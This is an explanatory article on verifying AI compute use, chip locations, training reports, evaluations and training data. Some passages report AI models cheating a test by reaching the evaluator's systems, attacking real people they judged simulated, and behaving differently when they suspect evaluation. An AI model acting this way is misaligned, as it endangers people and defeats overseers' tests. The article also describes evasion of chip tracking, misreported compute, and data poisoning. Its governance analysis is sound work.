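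Running several protected virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, is a normal way to use the hardware, and NVIDIA added support for it in August 2025. For multi-GPU work, NVIDIA's newer container software requires all of a server's GPUs to go to a single virtual machine, which would leave none for a hidden virtual machine. But this is a condition of NVIDIA's support, and the server's operator runs the software that assigns the GPUs, so the operator could assign them differently. The operator could also shut down the declared job an hour later and give the same GPUs to another job.

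Gloria Z estimates how much this could matter. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If the developer diverts 1% of the total, the hidden work gets

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations for a training run. The hidden work would reach that threshold in about 116 days. The developer could divert the 1% by setting aside 100 GPUs, or by using all 10,000 for about 14 minutes a day.

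Asking for reports at random times would help in the second case. If all the GPUs are unavailable for 1% of the day, the verifier needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of catching the developer, the same number as when 1% of records are false. This works only if the developer can't pause the hidden job and restore the declared one before answering. Gloria Z suggests challenges with a short time limit, which a GPU could meet only if the declared model were already in its memory. In the first case, the 100 GPUs might not be on the verifier's list, and an attestation report doesn't by itself show where a chip is or how many others its owner has.

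A counter built into the chip could cover every workload, declared or not. Ansari reports that the H100 already counts operations and data transfers. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer weak protection against a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

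Detailed counters can also leak information. Researchers have shown that performance readings from AMD's protected virtual machines can reveal secrets, because some operations behave differently depending on the data. A daily total would reveal much less than frequent readings, but it would also give the verifier less to compare with the developer's account of what the chips were doing.

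## Checking where AI chips are located

A signed report from a chip can identify the chip and the software it loaded, but not the country it is in. The United States needs to know the country because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through companies elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 GPUs to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

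The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has such limited resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. BIS is the verifier, and whichever company holds the chips is the prover.

### How a timed reply limits distance

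AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons against using GPS to locate chips. An owner can feed a receiver false signals, and real signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. The main alternative is to time a message.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
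3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip is at most this far away:

d = v × t / 2

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If a message to the chip and the reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km from the sender. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so if the message went by fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km.

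The 1,500 km limit is safer against a determined smuggler, because a private chain of microwave towers could carry signals faster than fibre. Radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light. The true distance is usually well below either limit, since cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign.

Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. Forwarding the challenge through a computer in Singapore wouldn't help the owner, because the message would still have to travel to China and back. The chip also can't sign its answers in advance, because the random number in the challenge can't be predicted.

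An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Added delay, whether from the owner or a busy network, only makes the chip look farther away. The server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

### What the timing takes for granted

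The reply shows where the key is. The chip is in the same place only if the key has never left it. That depends on how the manufacturer created and certified the key and on how well the chip protects it. A smuggler who extracted a GPU's key, as the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from server processors, could put the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer's replies would still be fast and correctly signed. Because each chip has its own key, diverting 10,000 chips this way might require extracting 10,000 keys, unless a design flaw exposed many at once.

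The landmark server must also be where the verifier thinks it is. If a server listed in Singapore were really in Shenzhen, smuggled chips near Shenzhen would pass the location check. Landmark servers can time one another's responses, so a server that has been moved far away cannot answer its neighbours quickly enough. But this works only if the neighbours report accurate timings and are in their listed locations, so someone must have visited some of them in person.

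Finally, the verifier needs a record of each chip's intended location, which is the reference value for this check. A reply from near Singapore is suspicious if the recorded location is Norway, but not if the owner has permission to keep the chip in Singapore. The intended location can change whenever someone resells the chip.

### Three routes in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a November report by MIT Technology Review, lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip.

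| Route | What BIS learns | Where an unverified claim first enters |
|---|---|---|
| Facility inspection | What an inspector found at a site on one day | The list of chips that should be there, and the assumption that the equipment on show is real |
| Company attestation | What the company says about its chips | The company's statement itself |
| Signal-based check | That a key was within a certain distance of a server | The link between key and chip, the server's location, and the record of where the chip should be |

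Company attestations are the weakest way to check where chips are, since a company that diverted its chips would be the one vouching for their location. The risk of prosecution for making a false statement to a government may deter an established cloud company, but it would do little to deter a shell company whose owners plan to abandon it once the chips have crossed the border.

Smugglers have found ways to fool on-site inspectors. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with non-functional replica servers after sending the real chips elsewhere. An inspector could detect the replicas by having each chip sign a random number on the spot, but the inspection would then also rely on the chip's key.

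Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. With enough warning, a company could move incriminating equipment out or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors already know to guard against this.

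Inspections have a clear advantage at data centres with no internet connection, where chips can't answer a remote server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites these sites as a reason to allow audits as an alternative.

### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

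Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had told him something different in private. When they discussed the technical questions with him, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

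Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because recent NVIDIA chips can already sign a report and timing the reply is simple. It doesn't fully address the association's objection, though, because a company could be able to build a tracking system without anyone knowing how well it would withstand smugglers with millions of dollars at stake.

NVIDIA has since moved some way towards meeting the bill's requirements. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location from data about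 the server and signal delays.

NVIDIA has not announced a start date or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The outlet also cites a Tech Times article saying that Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which would leave out the older H100. NVIDIA says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

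The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By July, the Office of Senator Banks expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the final defence package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text. Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would choose which methods count.

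### The CSET study and the register of intended locations

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, in September 2026. The study assesses these methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates signal-based checks and physical inspections above the alternatives, which include inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. It considers a centralised signal-based system, with inspectors following up the leads it generates, the most robust and feasible option.

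Cost is one reason to combine signal-based checks with inspections. A server can challenge the same chip every hour, while each inspection requires sending someone to a data centre. In a companion analysis, CSET concludes that signal-based checks are more cost-effective than inspections and that the best system would probably need only a few visits. The study calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". A working system would require paying for servers, keeping the records up to date and investigating suspicious chips.

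Feldgoise and colleagues expect location verification to help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but they leave policymakers to decide whether to adopt it. They think its shortcomings, which limit its net value, have had too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET estimates at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, again relying on Tech Times. In fibre, 32 km adds about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

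A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will correctly show that they are in Malaysia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the bill as an amendment, which would have the Commerce Department look for ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion. The department issued separate rules on remote access in November.

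CSET's most important recommendation for the chain of checks is that, if policymakers go ahead, one body should keep a register of where each chip is meant to be, verify that it is there, and report any chip that isn't. It should keep doing so however many times a chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

The alternative to a single register is to make each owner responsible for its own chips. Suppose NVIDIA sells 1,000 GPUs to a server maker, which sells them to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells them to a cloud company in Indonesia. If the distributor secretly sends 200 to China, it should report them missing but has an incentive not to. The cloud company can truthfully account for the 800 it received. With a single register, the other 200 would remain listed under the distributor until somebody accounted for them.

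BIS would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, who start from an inventory of nuclear material that the state itself writes. BIS could start from the manufacturer's production and sales records, which a chip smuggler doesn't write. Those records can already expose some diversion. Epoch AI's report includes the case of a cloud company that reportedly held far fewer chips than it had imported.

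A central register doesn't stop people from submitting false information. The distributor could falsely report selling the 200 GPUs to a customer in Thailand. A signal-based check would expose the lie if the chips didn't respond from there, as long as the register listed the right keys and nobody had extracted them. CSET recommends having a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, because NVIDIA supplies both the chips and the tool that checks them.

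### What a silent or missing chip proves

A fast, correctly signed reply can show that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, if its key is secure, but a slow reply or no reply proves much less. A chip may not reply because someone smuggled it, or because it is in a shipping container, switched off in a warehouse, broken, behind a strict firewall or in a data centre with no internet connection.

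Suppose BIS tracks 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken and disconnected 1,000 of them. If 4% of the other 99,000 are silent on a given day for ordinary reasons, that adds 3,960 silent chips, so only about one silent chip in five would be smuggled. That proportion should rise as some chips come out of storage and owners explain why others are silent, so a chip that stays silent for six months is more suspicious than one that misses a day. BIS would still need an inspector to find out what had happened to it.

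If the inspector visits the recorded site and the chip isn't there, the register is wrong. But the chip's absence doesn't show whether the owner smuggled it, sold it legally without updating the record, or scrapped it.

Regulators could instead make chips less useful if they don't report their location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that future chips might let regulators remotely lock or slow down hardware in restricted locations. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A smuggler could still hide such a chip, but would have to defeat the licence check to use it.

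## Developers' reports to regulators on training runs

A chip can be where the register lists it and still be training a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Governments learn about training runs mostly from the developers themselves. Laws in the EU, California and New York decide which developers have to report based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers calculate this figure themselves, so it starts out as an unverified claim, like a state's initial declaration of nuclear material.

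### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated the total. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the Commission's full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

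| Law or programme | Who it covers | What the government receives | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | A notification, and technical documents on request | The Commission, which can demand records and test the model itself |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Reports of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of some risk assessments | The attorney general can sue, but no agency routinely inspects training runs |
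| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a disclosure statement from large developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
| US voluntary framework, under a June 2026 executive order | Developers that choose to take part | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | The federal government, within the access a developer offers |

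The United States once had a reporting duty closer to the EU's. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and to report the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a compute total. Each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations, and one that decides it hasn't can say nothing to the regulator. The EU has a similar gap, because a developer that estimates its model's training compute at less than 10^25 operations has no duty to notify anyone. The first unverified claim may therefore be a calculation in the developer's own files that no regulator has seen.

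### One compute figure, calculated twice

Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 accept two ways of estimating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. For most language models the architecture-based estimate is

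6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The 6 is an approximation. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips. Suppose the developer used 16,000 of them, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 65 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieved 40% of their maximum speed, a figure called utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives

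16,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 65 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Both methods put the model well above the EU threshold, though below the one in California and New York. But they use six inputs in total, and only one is public.

| Input | Value | Who knows it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | Nobody, unless the developer releases the weights |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | Nobody |
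| Chips used | 16,000 | The cloud company, if the developer rents them |
| Maximum speed of each chip | 10^15 operations per second | Everyone, because the manufacturer publishes it |
| Utilisation | 40% | Nobody |
| Length of the run | 65 days | The cloud company, if the developer rents the chips |

If the developer declares 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the first formula gives 9.6 × 10^24, and the same model falls below the threshold. Releasing the weights would let anyone count the parameters, but it wouldn't expose the lie, because the number of training tokens can't be read from the weights. A regulator might find the figure low, since a well-known rule of thumb suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, or 8 trillion for this model. But developers depart from this rule for many reasons, so a low figure would only justify asking questions.

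The hardware estimate offers little protection, because the developer can change its inputs too. The developer could declare a run of just over 17 days, or keep the 65 days and declare a utilisation of just under 11%. Either change also gives 9.6 × 10^24, so the two methods agree as closely as before.

Even an honest developer's two estimates may not be independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the operations from the first formula by the most the chips could have done in that time, which here is 3.6 × 10^25 divided by 9.0 × 10^25, or 40%. If the developer then uses this 40% in the second formula, the result will be the same as the first estimate. Comparing the two would reveal an arithmetic error but not a wrong token count.

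The rules also leave room for honest error. PPC Land reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that declares 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations could be within that margin and still have used 1.25 × 10^25. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU, lists complex architectures among the difficulties in estimating compute. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used.

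Developers can also omit computation from their reports. According to PPC Land, the EU total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main run. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^24 on later training is over the threshold, but it can appear to be under it by declaring only the main run, even if every number it gives is true.

### Power meters, cloud bills and chip sales

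Two matching estimates are stronger evidence when they come from parties that would have to collude to produce the match. Outside records could help provide this kind of check.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16,000 of them running for 65 days would use about 17,500 megawatt-hours at full power, before counting cooling and other equipment. A 17-day run would use about 4,700. If the electricity company's meter showed the larger amount, the developer would have to explain the other 48 days of use. It could say the chips were serving customers, and the meter reading couldn't disprove that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that power meters attached to the chips also can't reveal anything about the computation itself.

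The AI Act already requires developers to include energy consumption in their technical documentation, but a developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. A regulator can't use that estimate to check the developer's report of computing resources, because the estimate is calculated from the same numbers. For that check, the regulator needs the meter reading, preferably from the electricity company.

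A cloud bill would make the discrepancy harder to explain. The real run used about 25 million chip-hours, and the declared one would have used 6.7 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the real run would cost $50 million and the declared one $13 million. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal in which developers give notice of large training runs in advance and cloud companies verify the notice before granting access to the chips. This works best when the cloud company has no interest in the result. Google trains its models on its own chips and in its own data centres, so it would be verifying its own notices, and some other cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they supply.

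Sales records show how many chips a developer could have used. A company that has bought 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, so it probably hasn't reached it in a short run. Sales records rule out very little for a company with 16,000 chips, because it could pass the threshold in 18 days.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest combining such evidence in what they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The owner then argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart admit that this argument is hard to make. The argument also depends on the list of chips being complete.

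### Evaluation results as measurements

A developer whose model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute can still argue that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the argument has to rest on what the model can do. The evidence would presumably include evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks and record how it behaves. An evaluation can record that behavior accurately and still mislead regulators about what the model can do.

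A developer may test a different model from the one people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available for general use, while Mythos, which is more permissive on biology and cybersecurity, goes only to vetted customers. A test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests would be weak evidence of how often Mythos does. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in a trusted execution environment to show that the weights in the test are the weights in use. That would catch a substituted model, but if two products share weights, a hash of the weights can't show which safeguards were on.

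Test conditions also affect evaluation results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems. If the institute had recorded only a failure, the result would have reflected the faulty setup rather than the model's ability. Undetected cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. The institute built a monitor to detect cheating, but treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

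The hardest thing to establish is whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Recent models often notice that a situation looks artificial. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intended. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

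In the worst case, this could make a test almost useless. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 tests, it would misbehave in about two of the other 40. The developer could truthfully report a rate of 0.2%, which is 25 times lower than the 5% rate when the model doesn't suspect a test.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and there is little evidence on whether suspicion does change it. Anthropic had a judge score audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's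 behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated replays, the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. Believing that it was in a test may have made it behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that misjudges what is real in a test can do the same in use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

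### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Regulators could ask an independent organisation to examine a developer's evidence. The best recent example is a voluntary review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and METR reviewed that argument in October.

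For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

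This is useful to a regulator because if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, whereas good safeguards might have lasted longer. But Jurkovic and colleagues could test only whether the evidence supported the conclusion. If Anthropic had misreported an experiment or left out an embarrassing one, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing. METR's earlier reviews had a similar limit. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied for its nonpublic evidence on Anthropic's own documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

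Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

An arrangement announced on 15 October expanded METR's access to Anthropic. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. Reviewers with this kind of access can find evidence that nobody chose to show them. Early results partly support this. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

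METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the redactions in general terms. An outsider who accepts those conclusions therefore relies partly on METR's judgement instead of relying entirely on Anthropic.

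In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves and tell good reviewers from lenient ones.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The second objection is more serious. METR's published criticisms suggest that its ties haven't silenced it, but a company under pressure could end the arrangement. By contrast, the Commission's power to demand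 records doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Whistleblowers and fines

Somebody at the company usually knows the true number of training tokens. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods can cover almost any claim, including ones that no instrument can measure. The UN board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware.

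A false declaration is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. If 50 employees know that the declared figure is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five employees, it is under 10%. These figures are probably too high because they assume that employees decide independently, when in fact they share a manager and often own stock in the company. But it would be hard to keep all but five people from knowing that the figure for a 65-day run on 16,000 chips was false.

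SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and knows the token count may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report internally. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act.

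SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

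A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If the company sees a 10% chance of exposure, its expected fine is $30 million in the EU and $100,000 for a single violation in California. The EU fine would deter a company that expects to gain a few million dollars by avoiding a regulator's attention, but the California fine hardly would unless the company also feared for its reputation. Individuals may have more to fear, because knowingly lying to a US federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the company volunteered the information.

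To penalize a false statement, a regulator also needs the statement to be specific enough to disprove. "We trained on 4 trillion tokens" is specific enough, but Cotra considers most of what AI companies say publicly about the risk of losing control of AI too vague to prove or disprove. The regulator therefore has to ask for numbers, dates and named models.

The Commission still needs proof when an employee reports that the model was really trained on 15 trillion tokens. The employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the Commission shouldn't fine anyone based on the report alone. But it can use the report to decide which records to demand, such as the logs of what data went into the model during the 48 days the developer left out.

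## Training-data logs and proofs of training

A developer could respond to a demand for its data logs by writing false ones. This would be much harder if it had already published a commitment to its data, because anyone could compare the logs with the commitment. Sharif (2026) proposes a format for such commitments in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, and it expired on 2 October by its own terms.

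### A signed record of a training corpus

Sharif's format uses a Merkle tree, the structure behind many transparency logs, to commit to a whole corpus (the collection of text a model learns from) with a single hash. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the results in the same way until one hash, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄, this gives

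root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

Changing one letter in the third document changes h₃, then the hash above it, and then the root. Publishing the root therefore commits the developer to every document.

The developer can also prove that one document is in the corpus without revealing the others. To prove that the third document is included, it supplies that document, h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and anyone can use these to recompute the root. For 15 million documents, the proof needs at most 24 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

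The draft includes an example record for an invented corpus of that size. One signature covers all its fields, but an outsider could check only some of them.

| Field | Value in the example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| `merkle_root` | A single hash | Whether a document, or a full copy of the corpus, matches it |
| `document_count` | 15 million | The count, given a full copy |
| `total_tokens` | 1.2 trillion | The count, given a full copy and the tokenizer |
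| `all_licensed` | true | Nothing, from the record alone |
| `license_types` | CC BY 4.0, Apache 2.0, public domain | Nothing, because the record doesn't link licences to documents |
| `audit_date` | 1 March 2026 | Nothing, because the record doesn't name an auditor |
| `documents_flagged` | 0 | Little, because the record names the type of screening but gives no settings |

The entry "all_licensed: true" is the issuer's claim, and the signature adds no evidence that it is accurate, just as with a signed benchmark score. Verification software would not even flag the example's average of 80,000 tokens per document, which is about the length of a short novel.

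The entry "documents_flagged: 0" could be accurate and still mislead, because the screening may have missed documents it should have flagged. Sharif cites research showing that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. In this corpus, that would be one document in 60,000. An inspector drawing documents at random would need to read about 180,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it.

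The tree is little help to a publisher who wants to confirm that its book is *not* in the corpus. Even if the developer released all 15 million document hashes and the publisher searched them for the hash of its own file, the search would not find a copy with one comma missing, because that copy has a completely different hash.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, improve on a single licence field by including each document's source and licence in the data that the developer hashes. The developer can't relabel a document later without changing the root hash. The developer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a limit on the share of examples in one language. In their tests, the system recorded no quota violations. But if the developer had labelled a pirated book "public domain" at the start, the later proofs would not reveal that the label was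 false.

Sharif's format links the corpus to a model by putting the hash of the data record in the signed record for the weights. A verifier can follow these references from a model's answer back to the corpus, checking a signature at each step. Every check would still pass if the developer had trained the model on something else, because the reference shows only that the developer named this corpus.

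### Replaying the training

A proof of training is meant to show that training on particular data produced particular weights. The developer commits to the data and the weights, then either provides a zero-knowledge proof or lets someone re-execute parts of the training.

Replaying training to check a claim dates from 2021, when researchers introduced proof-of-learning as a way to settle who owns a model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes the log that proof-of-learning requires. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of documents. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and records which documents it used between checkpoints. A verifier can load one checkpoint, train on the listed documents and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

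When the verifier reruns part of the training, the result rarely matches the saved checkpoint exactly. Computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs don't always add in the same order. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a small distance of the checkpoint.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a harder problem, proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only had to stop cheats who use less computation than the original training did, since someone claiming a stolen model wants to avoid repeating that work. A developer hiding illegal data might be willing to use more. Proof-of-training-data therefore requires that no feasible amount of computation would let the developer find a second dataset that appears to produce the same weights.

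One simple way to cheat is to choose the starting weights. A developer could claim that training began with weights identical to the finished model's, which would leave little training to explain. It could also train on secret data first and begin the log afterwards. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, would use a statistical test to check that the starting weights are random. Choi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still pass such a test with starting weights chosen to suit the attack. In their scheme, the developer commits in advance to the random seed it will use in training.

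Replaying everything would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues look for suspicious segments first. A model briefly remembers the text it has just seen. They measure this with

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.8 on a document, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer used the document. If it doesn't, the verifier can replay that segment. In experiments on models with up to a billion parameters, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing cost.

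Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a practical check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one by only a few documents. The memorisation test is also better at confirming that the developer used the declared data than at finding data the developer left out of the log. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as future work how to prove that a developer had *not* used a particular dataset.

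### Can different data produce the same weights?

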